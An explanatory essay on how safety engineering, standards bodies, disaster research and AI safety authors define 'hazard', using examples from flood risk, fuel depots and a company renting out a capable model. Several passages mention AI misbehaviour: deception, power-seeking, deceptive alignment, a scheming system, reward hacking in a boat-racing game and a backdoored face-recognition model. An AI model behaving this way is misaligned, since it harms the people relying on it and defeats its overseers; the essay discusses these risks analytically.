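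Both hazards can lead to the loss of a company's secrets, but data can leave while the safeguards are well matched to the model, and a mismatch can last for months without any leak. The two constraints also require different work from the staff. The constraint against sending data forbids a single act, which a monitor could look for in outgoing traffic. The constraint on safeguards must hold at all times, so if the model's abilities outgrow the safeguards, the organisation must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. To do that, it needs a way to measure the model's abilities against the safeguards.

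The choice of system boundary also determines whose losses the analysis includes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of life, or of human control over critical infrastructure, as a loss to society, a higher-level stakeholder, and takes the developer's point of view. From that point of view, the theft of a model is a loss of intellectual property. An analyst working for a government might draw the boundary around the country and list the uncontrolled spread of the model instead.

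Experiments with accident analysis give some idea of how much trained people disagree. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a trial in which 30 safety practitioners analysed a 2018 collision in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a pedestrian. They used three methods, including STAMP-CAST, which comes from Leveson's school, and repeated the work four weeks later. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods. When the researchers compared ten of the practitioners with one another, agreement was significantly higher for STAMP-CAST than for the other two methods.

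This modestly supports Leveson's approach, but the task was easier than writing a hazard list. The researchers gave participants the contributory factors and, for STAMP-CAST, a finished diagram of who controlled what, so participants mostly had to sort the factors into categories. People writing a hazard list must also choose the boundary and name the hazards, which gives them more room to differ. In an earlier comparison by Goncalves Filho and colleagues, which the 2023 paper summarises, separate analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* overlapped by 65% in the causes they found with STAMP-CAST and by 38% with a rival method.

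*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that other analysts would probably identify different hazards, and calls this a standard property of such methods rather than a flaw. On this view, the methods exist to record the analysts' judgements so that others can check them. This defence is reasonable if somebody does check them. Because the hazards listed depend on the analysts, a regulator also learns little by comparing the lengths of two companies' lists.

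Ladkin's *What is System Safety?* sets a more demanding standard. Analysts have some choice over which conditions to call hazards, such as the temperature at which a reactor becomes dangerous, but their list should contain at least one precursor of every possible accident. Two quite different lists can both meet this standard, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either is wrong. But if one list contains a precursor of an accident and the other contains none, the second list fails. Ladkin adds that, in practice, analysts must stay open to the possibility that they have missed something important, and a second list from someone else is an easy way to check.

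### A model with no fixed use

Defining a hazard as a system state depends on knowing what the system is for. The test that excludes "aircraft in flight" from the list of hazards works because everyone knows aircraft are meant to fly. A general-purpose model has no comparably clear purpose. The same model may serve as a security tester's assistant, where writing code that breaks into a computer is normal work, and as a homework helper, where it should be prevented.

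*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that the risk of general-purpose models is intractable to assess because they have too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation regulators do not face this problem, because they certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to insist that evaluators first work out how to test a model for every conceivable task.

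Khlaaf's alternative is the *operational design domain*, an idea from automated driving. It is a stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A car that can drive itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its makers state where and when it may do so. Khlaaf extends the idea to AI in general by replacing road and weather with five categories:

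- the application, such as law, health or finance
- the people involved, from end users to those who label the training data
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the data, the model or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- the assets at stake, such as money, data and computing power

Assessors fix the application and then ask what could go wrong in each combination of the other categories. They must consider every category, even one that seems to carry no risk. The assessors rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, the developers add measures to reduce it, and the assessors rate it again until no undesirable risk remains. A company that offers the same model for several uses has to repeat the assessment for each.

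One worked entry in Khlaaf's template covers software that classifies images of skin cancer. Its training data represents some groups of people poorly, so the software may classify a cancer on a non-white patient's skin as benign. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. Under the criteria of the *STPA Handbook*, the unbalanced data would be a cause, and the hazard would be that the software reports a cancer as benign. But Khlaaf's table lists the use, the patient and the harm, which is much of what an analyst using the state sense needs to write that hazard.

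The ratings are a weaker point. Khlaaf leaves how to determine likelihoods outside the paper's scope, because a machine-learning model's design sets how it learns but not what it learns. Assessors can use the domain to identify which situations to rate, but not to estimate how often the model will go wrong in them.

The company that rents out its model would supply the missing purpose by stating a domain. It might offer intrusion work only to security professionals it has checked, and only against computers they have permission to test. The state to prevent is then "the service carries out intrusion work outside the stated domain", which is clearly linked to the loss. Uses that nobody foresaw also fall outside the domain, so the company does not need to list them.

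The domain is harder to enforce than to state. A car can often detect from its map and sensors that it has left the motorway or that snow is falling. But the company's domain depends partly on a customer's permission and intentions, and a request to probe a server looks the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed. The company can ask for proof before it opens an account and look for suspicious patterns afterwards, but between those checks staff may not know whether the system is in the hazardous state.

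## Hazard as a source of harm in safety standards and disaster research

The company that rents out its model knows what the model can do, even though it may not know whether its service is in a hazardous state. Under the definition international standards bodies recommend, the model's ability to exploit software flaws is itself the hazard, whatever state the service is in.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, wrote Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The guide's first edition already used this wording, and IEC also uses it in its vocabulary for electrical engineers.

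Guide 51 has separate terms for the steps between a hazard and the harm. A *hazardous situation* is one in which a hazard can reach people, property or the environment, and a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. If a workshop has a live cable with worn insulation, the cable is the hazard, an electrician working beside it is in a hazardous situation, touching the bare wire is a hazardous event, and the burn is the harm.

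In the guide, ISO/IEC holds that all products have some hazards, so it does not expect anyone to remove every one. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and advises committees to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" because buyers may take "safety" as a guarantee. A factory can therefore run for decades with a listed hazard, in the source sense, and still count as safe, whereas a hazard in the state sense is something to prevent.

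The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, points out that "potential source" can describe any element of a causal chain. If a pump gives a patient too much of a drug, the software error, the wrong number on the display and the excess drug are all potential sources of harm. The consultancy advises each organisation to settle on one element, such as the device's misbehaviour at its output. Leveson made a similar complaint about "potential to do harm", and it also applies to the source definition unless somebody narrows the term.

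### How the car industry narrows the definition

Standards for particular industries often narrow the general definition of a hazard. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *ISO 26262 용어*, an online glossary of the standard's terms, quotes its definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". The item is the system that the engineers are analysing, such as the brakes. A note adds that the restriction applies only within this family of standards, and that the general definition is still "potential source of harm".

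ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) accordingly leaves out fire, toxicity and electric shock unless a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. Under this standard, an airbag that inflates for no reason is a hazard, but petrol in the tank is not, even though it is a potential source of harm. Engineers then combine the hazard with a driving situation, because an airbag that inflates at motorway speed is far more dangerous than one that inflates in a car park. This resembles Leveson's formula, which also combines something wrong in the system with the surroundings.

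The word "malfunctioning" leaves out hazards that arise when a system works as designed, a gap that the state sense does not have. For example, a car's camera may work as its makers intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that the industry added another standard, SOTIF, for situations in which a system cannot be relied on to do its intended job.

### Things, events and conditions

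Public bodies word the definition differently. HSE, the British workplace regulator, advises employers in *Steps needed to manage risk*. UNDRR, the UN disaster-risk office, has an entry titled *Hazard* in a terminology that the General Assembly adopted in 2017. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how the military and its contractors should manage hazards in equipment. The current US aviation rule on safety management is in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

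| Body | What a hazard is | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | "things that may cause harm" | Source |
| UNDRR | A "process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life" or other damage | Source, including events |
| Department of Defense | A "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that does harm | State, without the worst case |
| eCFR | A "condition or an object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to" an incident or accident | Both |

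The British advice uses "hazard" more broadly than its definition suggests. It tells employers to think about chemicals and equipment, which are plainly sources, but also about unsafe work practices and the general state of the premises. ISO 45001, the international standard on health and safety at work, defines a hazard as a "source" but explicitly includes hazardous situations and circumstances in a note. ERA's *Hazard*, an entry in the EU railway agency's glossary, reproduces both the definition and the note.

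UNDRR lists floods, earthquakes and bacteria as hazards, along with dam failures, transport accidents and factory explosions. A factory's designers treat an explosion as an accident and the state that comes before it as the hazard, but the explosion is itself a hazard to officials planning for the town next door, because it may reach them from outside. The UN entry leaves out armed conflict, which international humanitarian law covers.

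The American military standard is closer to the state sense because it defines a hazard as a condition. But its definition uses the weak wording "could lead to", which Leveson rejected in 2011, so an aircraft in flight would count as a hazard. The Department of Defense also advises programmes that they should ideally eliminate a hazard by choosing a different design or material, which is how one would deal with a source. It uses the separate term "hazardous material" for any item or substance that could do harm because of its nature.

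The word "unplanned" is awkward for a company worried about attackers. According to Rodriguez (2012), *MIL-STD-882E* added it to emphasise that mishaps are not typically planned events. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional harm. A break-in is unplanned from the company's point of view, but the attacker plans it and intends the damage, so the company would have to adapt the definition before using it.

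In aviation, definitions of "hazard" have moved towards including sources. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2023) defined a hazard only as a "condition". The rule now adds "or an object", which better fits the mountains around the airport at Elkins. International bodies disagreed about whether to include objects. A document from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gave one definition with "object" and one without, pending agreement between the groups responsible. SM ICG, a group of aviation regulators, had favoured "condition" alone, but its *Hazard Taxonomy Examples* notes that ICAO later adopted "a condition or an object".

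### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers use the source sense in calculations as well as in lists. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on UNDRR's information site, gives the usual equation:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is how much people or things come into contact with the source of harm, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. UNISDR (2015), as the UN's disaster risk office was then known, calls risk "a function of" hazard, exposure and vulnerability, without specifying how they combine.

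Suppose a town has 500 houses near a river, each worth €200,000. Its planners consider three flood heights and assume that at most one occurs in any year. Higher water reaches more houses and does more damage to each.

| Height of flood | Chance in a year (hazard) | Houses reached (exposure) | Share of value lost (vulnerability) | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 1 in 20 | 40, worth €8 million | 10% | €40,000 |
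| 1.5 metres | 1 in 100 | 200, worth €40 million | 30% | €120,000 |
| 3 metres | 1 in 1,000 | 500, worth €100 million | 60% | €60,000 |
| Total | | | | €220,000 |

In this calculation, "hazard" measures how likely water of a given height is at a given place in a given year, and it would be the same if nobody lived there. If the town allows another 100 houses on land that only the two higher floods reach, the expected loss rises to €292,000 a year, although the river has not changed. If owners of the original houses instead protect them so that a 1.5-metre flood destroys 10% of their value rather than 30%, the expected loss falls to €140,000 a year.

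The source sense is not quite uniform. Guide 51 treats the hazard as the thing that can do harm and includes probability only in its definition of risk. In the flood equation, the hazard already includes a probability. A 1992 UN definition allowed the word to mean either a threatening event or the probability of a damaging one.

In Leveson's formula, the flood would be one of the environmental conditions, while the houses and the flood warnings would belong to the system that the planners control. Disaster researchers thus use "hazard" for roughly what she puts outside the system. This suits their work, since a town has more control over its houses than over the weather. The division isn't perfect, though, because PreventionWeb points out that building cities and changing the climate also alter where, how often and how severely floods and storms happen.

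Researchers can estimate a hazard numerically because they have catalogues of past events. These records are often too short to include the worst events. A 100-year record has less than a 10% chance of including a flood that happens on average once in 1,000 years. Researchers therefore add thousands of simulated events whose statistics match the record. Some AI safety authors have borrowed the equation, but it is unclear what they would use in place of a flood record.

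The equation also works best for one hazard at a time. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, Typhoon Yunya soaked the falling ash. Roofs collapsed under the weight, causing most of the 300 deaths directly associated with the eruption. Planners who added the separate risks from dry ash and a typhoon could have badly underestimated the danger.

### Acting on the source alone

If one factor in the equation is zero, the risk is zero, whatever the other two are. This is one reason regulators sometimes ban a chemical because of what it can do, without first estimating how much of it will reach people. Under its 2009 pesticide regulation, the European Union does not normally approve an active substance that it classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen.

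The case for this approach is strongest when exposure is hard to predict or reverse. Manufacturers used PCBs, a family of oily industrial chemicals, largely inside electrical equipment, where few people would touch them, so an estimate based on that use would have made exposure look small. But PCBs leaked out, broke down very slowly, and built up in fish and in the people who ate them. Nobody could undo the exposure by the time scientists could measure it.

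For some carcinogens, scientists cannot identify a dose below which there is no risk, so a regulator has no obvious safe limit to set. A laboratory can test a substance once, but exposure differs with every product and user. A rule based on the substance alone is quicker to apply and harder for a manufacturer to dispute by making optimistic assumptions about use.

However, such a rule can treat very different risks alike. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, put processed meat in the same group as tobacco smoke. The groups are based on how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, so a regulator who acted on the group alone would have to treat the two the same way. The agency estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, while smoking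 multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over.

A ban can also push manufacturers towards a substitute that scientists have studied less. Some makers of plastics replaced bisphenol A, which can mimic a hormone, with bisphenol S, and later studies found that bisphenol S had similar effects. The European pesticide rule depends on exposure as well as the source, because it allows an exception where people's exposure would be negligible.

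### The bow-tie diagram

A chemical plant or an oil depot usually cannot get rid of its main source of harm, because handling that source is its business. Many companies in these industries use a diagram that shows both the source, which they call the *hazard*, and the moment they lose control of it, which they call the *top event*. The top event is in the middle, with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right, so the diagram looks like a bow tie.

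The accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, shows how the parts are related. In December 2005 a gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a petrol tank, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow failed. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

An analyst could draw the bow tie for that tank as follows:

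- **Hazard:** storing petrol in bulk.
- **Top event:** petrol overflows the tank.
- **Threats**, on the left: a gauge sticks, or someone sends more fuel than the tank can hold.
- **Consequences**, on the right: an explosion, or fuel in the groundwater.
- **Barriers**, on the lines between: the separate switch lies between the stuck gauge and the overflow, and the wall around the tank lies between the overflow and the groundwater.

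Under the criteria in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the overflow is a hazard but storing petrol is not, because the depot exists to store it. Similarly, a bow tie diagram for air traffic might list "aircraft flying in busy airspace" as the hazard and "two aircraft come too close" as the top event. Leveson removes the first from her list of hazards and keeps the second.

A company that rents out an AI model could also draw a bowtie diagram. The hazard would be a model that can exploit software flaws, and the top event would be the service supplying working attack code to someone whose identity nobody has checked. A stolen identity would be one of the threats on the left, and a break-in would be a consequence on the right.

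However, the state sense of "hazard" also covers states that are not top events. A top event is the loss of control over a particular source, and some hazardous states have no such source. One of Leveson's hazards for train doors is that nobody can open them to escape between stations. The doors contain nothing dangerous that could get out, and the fire or smoke people are escaping may have started anywhere. An analyst who looked only for sources and how they escape control might not think of this hazard.

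### Is the dispute only verbal?

A bow-tie diagram can include both senses of "hazard", so the choice between them may seem unimportant. Ladkin, who thinks analysts must consider environmental conditions as well as system states, called the choice of names "a matter of denotation only". He had no objection to calling a pothole a hazard, as drivers commonly do, but noted that anyone who uses the word this way needs another term for the system state that contributes to the accident.

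The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed testing disputes like this one by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. The test can be applied to a wet floor. *Understanding risk assessment*, a guide from IOSH, a professional body for safety specialists, uses "hazard" for the wet floor itself. Blocking the floor off makes a fall less likely, but only cleaning up the spill removes the hazard. *What is a Hazard?*, from the safety consultancy Acmena, gives the hazard as "wet floor open to public", so a barrier removes it while the floor is still wet.

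The two sides disagree only about the word "hazard". Both accept that the floor is wet, that a barrier keeps people off it, and that someone who walks on it may fall. Acmena itself reconciles the two usages. The wet floor is the hazard if the analyst looks only at washing the floor, but it becomes one cause of a higher-level hazard if the analyst looks at the whole cleaning job.

A word can also have two meanings without causing confusion. The IEC notes that French uses *risque* for both hazard and risk. Readers can usually tell which is meant because a hazard comes with a qualifier, as in *risque de noyade* (drowning hazard).

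People who use different meanings of "hazard" without noticing can misread each other's numbers. Suppose a kitchen floor is wet once a day but open to the public while wet on only 12 days a year, and on average one person a year slips. An analyst who uses Acmena's meaning counts 12 hazards a year and records one fall for every 12 hazards. A colleague who uses IOSH's meaning counts 365 hazards a year, applies the same rate, and predicts about 30 falls instead of one. The Johner Institute similarly warns that people in an organisation without a common understanding of "hazard" may assess probabilities and risks wrongly. Giving the two meanings different names would prevent this mistake, so the dispute is still about words.

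The difference between the two meanings is more than verbal when a risk assessment form has no name or place for one of them. HSE requires employers with five or more staff to record the hazards, who might be harmed and how, and what the employer is doing about the risks. A manager could truthfully write "wet floor", "visitors may slip" and "barrier" without recording the state that must never occur, a wet floor with no barrier. A careful manager would think of that state anyway, but the form has no prompt for it.

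The reverse can happen with a form that has room only for states. If the only entry is "wet floor open to public", a reliable barrier deals with it completely, and nobody has a reason to ask whether the staff could clean the floor without water. When people argue over what to write in that single column, they are therefore deciding what others will check and what they may overlook.

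## What AI safety authors mean by hazard

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a four-part research programme for making machine-learning systems safe. They describe three parts in terms of hazards: robustness means withstanding them, monitoring means identifying them, and systemic safety means reducing those that arise when systems are deployed. The fourth part, alignment, is about steering systems towards what people value. In a footnote to an appendix, they suggest thinking of hazards as "factors that have the potential to cause harm". This is the source sense, and the word "factors" makes it very broad.

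Their example, given in a footnote, is a wet floor, which IOSH's guide for safety specialists also uses. The risk is the product of how common the hazard is, how much contact people have with it, and how much harm it does. A fan, which represents systemic safety, lowers the risk by drying the floor sooner. A warning sign, which represents monitoring, lowers it because people who heed the sign stay off the floor. Young adults face a lower risk than the elderly because a fall does them less damage, and their resilience represents robustness. The example has no counterpart for alignment, although they write that alignment makes systems inherently less hazardous. The nearest equivalent would be a floor that doesn't get slippery.

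### Five abstract hazards

Hendrycks and colleagues also name five "abstract hazards" that create risks:

- *Known unknowns* are hazards that people have identified but do not fully understand.
- *Unknown unknowns* are hazards that nobody has identified.
- *Emergence* covers hazards that appear only when a system grows or its parts come together.
- *Long tails* are unusual or extreme events.
- *Adversaries and deception* covers any person, system or force that aims to attack, subvert or deceive.

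The categories overlap, as the authors acknowledge. The 1987 stock market crash was a long-tail event. It was also a known unknown to the few people who saw it coming and an unknown unknown to almost everybody else. Whether a hazard is a known unknown or an unknown unknown thus depends on what the observer knows, and an unknown unknown becomes a known unknown when somebody notices it.

The paper uses the categories to compare 12 research problems, marking which hazards each one would help with. Anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before, helps with all five. Value learning, which tries to teach models what people care about, helps only with known unknowns. This comparison can guide someone choosing what to study, but it does not describe any particular system.

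The same paper also uses the word for something more concrete. It calls for large research groups to test models for *hazardous capabilities*, such as running malicious code that a user supplies or writing convincing falsehoods on any subject, because designers often do not know what a large model can do. GPT-3, an early large language model, became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had explicitly taught it to. Developers have to prevent or remove any hazardous capability they find, and they may struggle to tell whether it is gone or only harder to bring out.

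### Research areas as terms of the risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a paper for researchers who worry about existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. An *inherent hazard* belongs to the system itself, like the dangerous materials in a chemical plant, while a *systemic hazard* comes from the organisation and society around it. A *threat* is a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. In the example of the company that rents out its model, a criminal customer is a threat and therefore also a hazard, and the model's ability to find software flaws is an inherent hazard.

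They also adopt the disaster researchers' equation, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. "Hazard" in the equation means how severe and widespread the hazard is, and they note that the multiplication sign only indicates that the terms interact. In their examples, a chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, a firm that fears a data leak by choosing more trustworthy vendors, and a driver by slowing down. "Hazard" refers to a substance in the first example and to people in the second. In the third it refers to the car's speed, which Leveson would count as part of the system's state.

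Hendrycks and Mazeika then assign each of the four research areas to a term of the equation.

| Research area | What it reduces | Example from AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Models that an attacker cannot easily fool |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Tools that detect misuse or hidden abilities |
| Alignment | The hazard itself | Models that do not lie or seek power |
| Systemic safety | All three, in the surroundings | Software that finds and repairs insecure code |

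The assignment lets researchers quickly see which kind of protection a project adds, but the terms do not carry over exactly. In the flooded town, the houses are vulnerable and their owners bear the loss, whereas in robustness research the vulnerable thing is usually the model, and someone else may bear the loss. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. An attacker has tampered with the model so that it admits anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery, which puts the people in the building in danger.

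For a company that rents out its model, the most important vulnerability is in other people's software. Research on repairing that software belongs to systemic safety, not robustness. Monitoring reduces exposure only if somebody acts on the warning or the detector can trigger a safe fallback by itself.

Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the equation by dividing by people's ability to cope. They conclude that existential risk is unlimited, because people's ability to cope might be zero if they lost control of a powerful AI system. That conclusion takes the arithmetic literally, which is hard to reconcile with their remark about the multiplication sign. It also ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction equal to a near certainty.

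### Eight speculative hazards

The same authors list eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that might contribute to existential risk from AI:

- *Weaponization:* malicious people turn AI to destructive purposes.
- *Enfeeblement:* people delegate so many important tasks to machines that they lose the know-how to govern themselves.
- *Eroded epistemics:* misinformation or highly persuasive AI makes society less rational.
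- *Proxy misspecification:* a system pursues a faulty objective too hard and produces a world that people do not want.
- *Value lock-in:* technology entrenches the values of one powerful group, or groups get stuck in a bad arrangement.
- *Emergent functionality:* new abilities or goals appear without warning.
- *Deception:* a system misleads people because doing so is often rewarding.
- *Power-seeking:* a system gathers power because power helps with many different goals.

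The paper defines a hazard separately from a failure mode, which is a particular way a system might fail, but it does not label which items are hazards and which are failure modes. Weaponization is something people do, while deception and power-seeking are ways a system might behave. Proxy misspecification is a flaw developers introduce when they state a goal. Enfeeblement is a condition of society that anyone who values self-government would already call a loss. The items therefore come from different points along the path to a catastrophe, and one could cause another, as when a badly specified goal leads a system to seek power.

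### The citation of Leveson

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite two works for their definition of a hazard. One is B. Wayne Blanchard's guide to emergency management terms, prepared for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The other is *Engineering a Safer World*, in which Leveson defines a hazard as a system state and rejects wording much like Hendrycks and Mazeika's.

Leveson's objection concerns system states, while Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of harm, so her objection does not refute their definition, but her book does not support it either. Their definition fits better with disaster research, which also supplied their terms "exposure" and "vulnerability".

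They follow Leveson much more closely in explaining how accidents happen. They treat safety as a property that emerges from the whole system of people and machines, and they adapt her diagram of how managers, regulators and operators control one another. They criticise analysts who search for a single "root cause", because complex systems contain feedback loops and many contributing factors. They think researchers can improve safety without fixing any specific failure, for example by making safety features cheaper or by reducing false alarms so that operators do not start to ignore alarms.

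When they apply these ideas to anomaly detection, their usage shifts within a few lines. They write that detectors help to identify hazards "such as novel failure modes", which makes a hazard a way of failing. They also say that detectors reduce an operator's exposure to hazards, which fits the definition of a hazard as a source. They then write that a detector can catch unusual behaviour before the system "drifts into a more hazardous state". This is close to the state sense, but it allows degrees, which Leveson treats separately as hazard level.

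In the same passage, they say that anomaly detection adds "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% reliability gives one nine and 99.99% gives four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. Someone who used only this measure from the paper would miss accidents like the one at Moerdijk, where nothing had failed, although the paper's discussion of systems would help to correct that.

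### The textbook version

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, first published in 2025, keeps the definition almost unchanged. A hazard, also called a "risk source", is "a source of danger that could cause harm". Examples include a flammable substance, broken glass and a shark, which poses no risk if nobody goes into the water. The AI example is *distribution shift*, a change in the environment that exposes a system to conditions unlike those in its training. The book calls a person who deliberately contaminates training data a threat.

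As the shark example shows, an advantage of the source sense is that it separates a danger's existence from its likelihood. Hendrycks makes the same point about AI. A demonstration that a system could seize control of critical infrastructure does not show that the risk is high, because the risk also depends on how likely the system is to try.

The textbook expands the equation to four terms and adds up the results:

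Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum runs over every *hazardous event* h. Hendrycks defines a hazard as a source, but the formula requires something that can happen. If the hazard is a volcano, its probability is 1 because it already exists. The eruption is uncertain, so Hendrycks writes "P(eruption)" in that example. Switching from source to event causes no problem for volcanoes because the relevant event is obvious. But a model that finds software flaws might contribute to a break-in, a repair or nothing, so assessors have to decide which events to include before calculating the sum.

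The textbook's scheme no longer uses the term "alignment". It links robustness to vulnerability, monitoring to exposure, and "control" to the level of the hazard, while systemic safety covers the AI's surroundings. Its worked example is *proxy gaming*, in which a system learns to score well on an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues described a program that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

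Hendrycks suggests measures against proxy gaming for each term of the equation. Developers can reduce exposure by monitoring for odd behaviour, lower the hazard by limiting the system's power, and reduce vulnerability by making the proxy more accurate. The last measure could just as well count as lowering the hazard, since the system exploits the inaccuracy. The equation is useful here for generating ideas, but it does not sort them reliably. It is easier to apply to the icy road in *Risk Decomposition*, a page of exercises that accompanies the book. Grit reduces the hazard, driving less reduces exposure, and a seatbelt reduces vulnerability.

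Hendrycks calls proxy gaming a hazard, a risk and a threat in the same passage, although a threat is supposed to have malicious intent. This is probably just ordinary English. Khlaaf complains that AI authors often use the three words interchangeably, although the words have different connotations in their original fields.

### Standards, incident reports and risk assessments

Other AI authors start from engineering standards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its definition of a hazard, a "potential source of harm", from ISO 12100, a machinery safety standard. It formalizes the definition by giving every hazard a type, a severity and a source, such as a hot surface or a heavy load. This works well for a robot, whose software can in principle check how far a person is from a hot pan. A language model's capabilities have no location,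 so an assessor cannot use distance to judge who is in danger.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply ISO/IEC Guide 51 to *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries without enough of the hazard analysis that normally comes first. They also insist that developers define hazards clearly and consistently, and they test the definition on *goal misspecification*, where developers give a system an objective that does not match what they want.

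Feakins and colleagues regard goal misspecification as an established hazard. But some of the safety cases they discuss cover only catastrophes, which one group of researchers defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues therefore ask when goal misspecification becomes a hazardous event and who should decide. It might have to pass such a threshold, or it might count only in a superintelligent system that is scheming against its developers.

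Under Guide 51, a potential source of harm is a hazard whether the harm is large or small, and the size of the harm matters only when assessors estimate the risk. A model that flatters its users might harm them psychologically without causing a catastrophe, so a flaw in its goals would still be a hazard. Deciding which harms the analysis should cover is the difficult part. In STPA, stakeholders do this at the start by agreeing on a list of losses.

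The paper's case study does not strictly follow the guide's terms. It presents as "hazardous events" both a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. But a capability is a lasting condition, like the worn cable in a workshop. In Guide 51's terms, the capability would be the hazard, and the event would be the model explaining to someone how to make a nerve agent.

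Policymakers often treat a hazard as an event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *AI hazard* as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems could plausibly lead to an *AI incident*. An incident harms people's health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* describes incidents as actual harms and hazards as potential dangers.

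These terms are easy to confuse with Leveson's. An OECD incident is roughly her accident, and many OECD hazards would be her incidents, events that could have caused a loss but did not. If a customer gets working attack code from the company's model and never uses it, the OECD could record a hazard, while Leveson could record an incident in which the system had entered a hazardous state. The OECD's "circumstance" might also cover the release of a capable model, depending on how broadly an official interprets "plausibly".

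Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace that estimates how likely accidents are and how severe they would be. Because nobody can list every way in which a general-purpose model might do harm, they begin with four "aspects":

- the system's capabilities
- its specialist knowledge
- its *affordances*, such as the interfaces and surroundings that let it act
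- the areas of life in which harm could occur

Assessors divide each aspect into smaller parts until they reach individual hazards. For example, starting from a model's knowledge of psychology might lead them to the hazard of AI-driven phishing aimed at particular people. They examine capabilities to find hazards, but a capability is not necessarily a hazard itself. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. For the company's model, they would imagine it becoming much better at finding software flaws while the customers, filters and staff stayed the same.

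This partly gets around the problem of a model with no fixed purpose. The company does not know all its customers' plans, but it can test what the model can do. However, the resulting list has no natural end, and the authors describe their lowest-level entries as illustrative.

They also separate *competence-based* hazards, in which a system succeeds at something people do not want, from *incompetence-based* ones, in which it fails at something they do want. A model that expertly helps a hacker break into a computer is a competence-based hazard. Like Leveson's hazards, competence-based hazards can occur without any failure. Wisakanto and colleagues expect them to cause greater harm and to be harder to foresee, because testers mostly check whether a system does its intended job.

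Schnitzer and colleagues use "AI hazard" for a root cause of risk, the kind of explanation Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against. Schnitzer's team sorts hazards by the stage of a system's life, by the methods that suit them, and by whether developers should address them in the AI application or the wider system. They aim to work out when and how to treat each hazard, and who should do it. For someone assigning tasks to a development team, a root cause may be more useful than a description of the accident it could cause.

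### Six kinds of thing

Risk management standards already separate some of the things that AI authors group together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows a process in which assessors identify sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences, each under its own name. When AI authors use "hazard" for several of these, it helps to ask which one they mean.

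| Kind of thing | Example of a hazard | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone who deliberately contaminates training data | Hendrycks |
| Capability | Writing convincing falsehoods on any subject | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Tendency | Seeking power | Hendrycks and Mazeika |
| Event | A malfunction that could plausibly lead to an injury | OECD |
| Output | Biased text that harms some groups more than others | Khlaaf |
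| State | Safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities | *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* |

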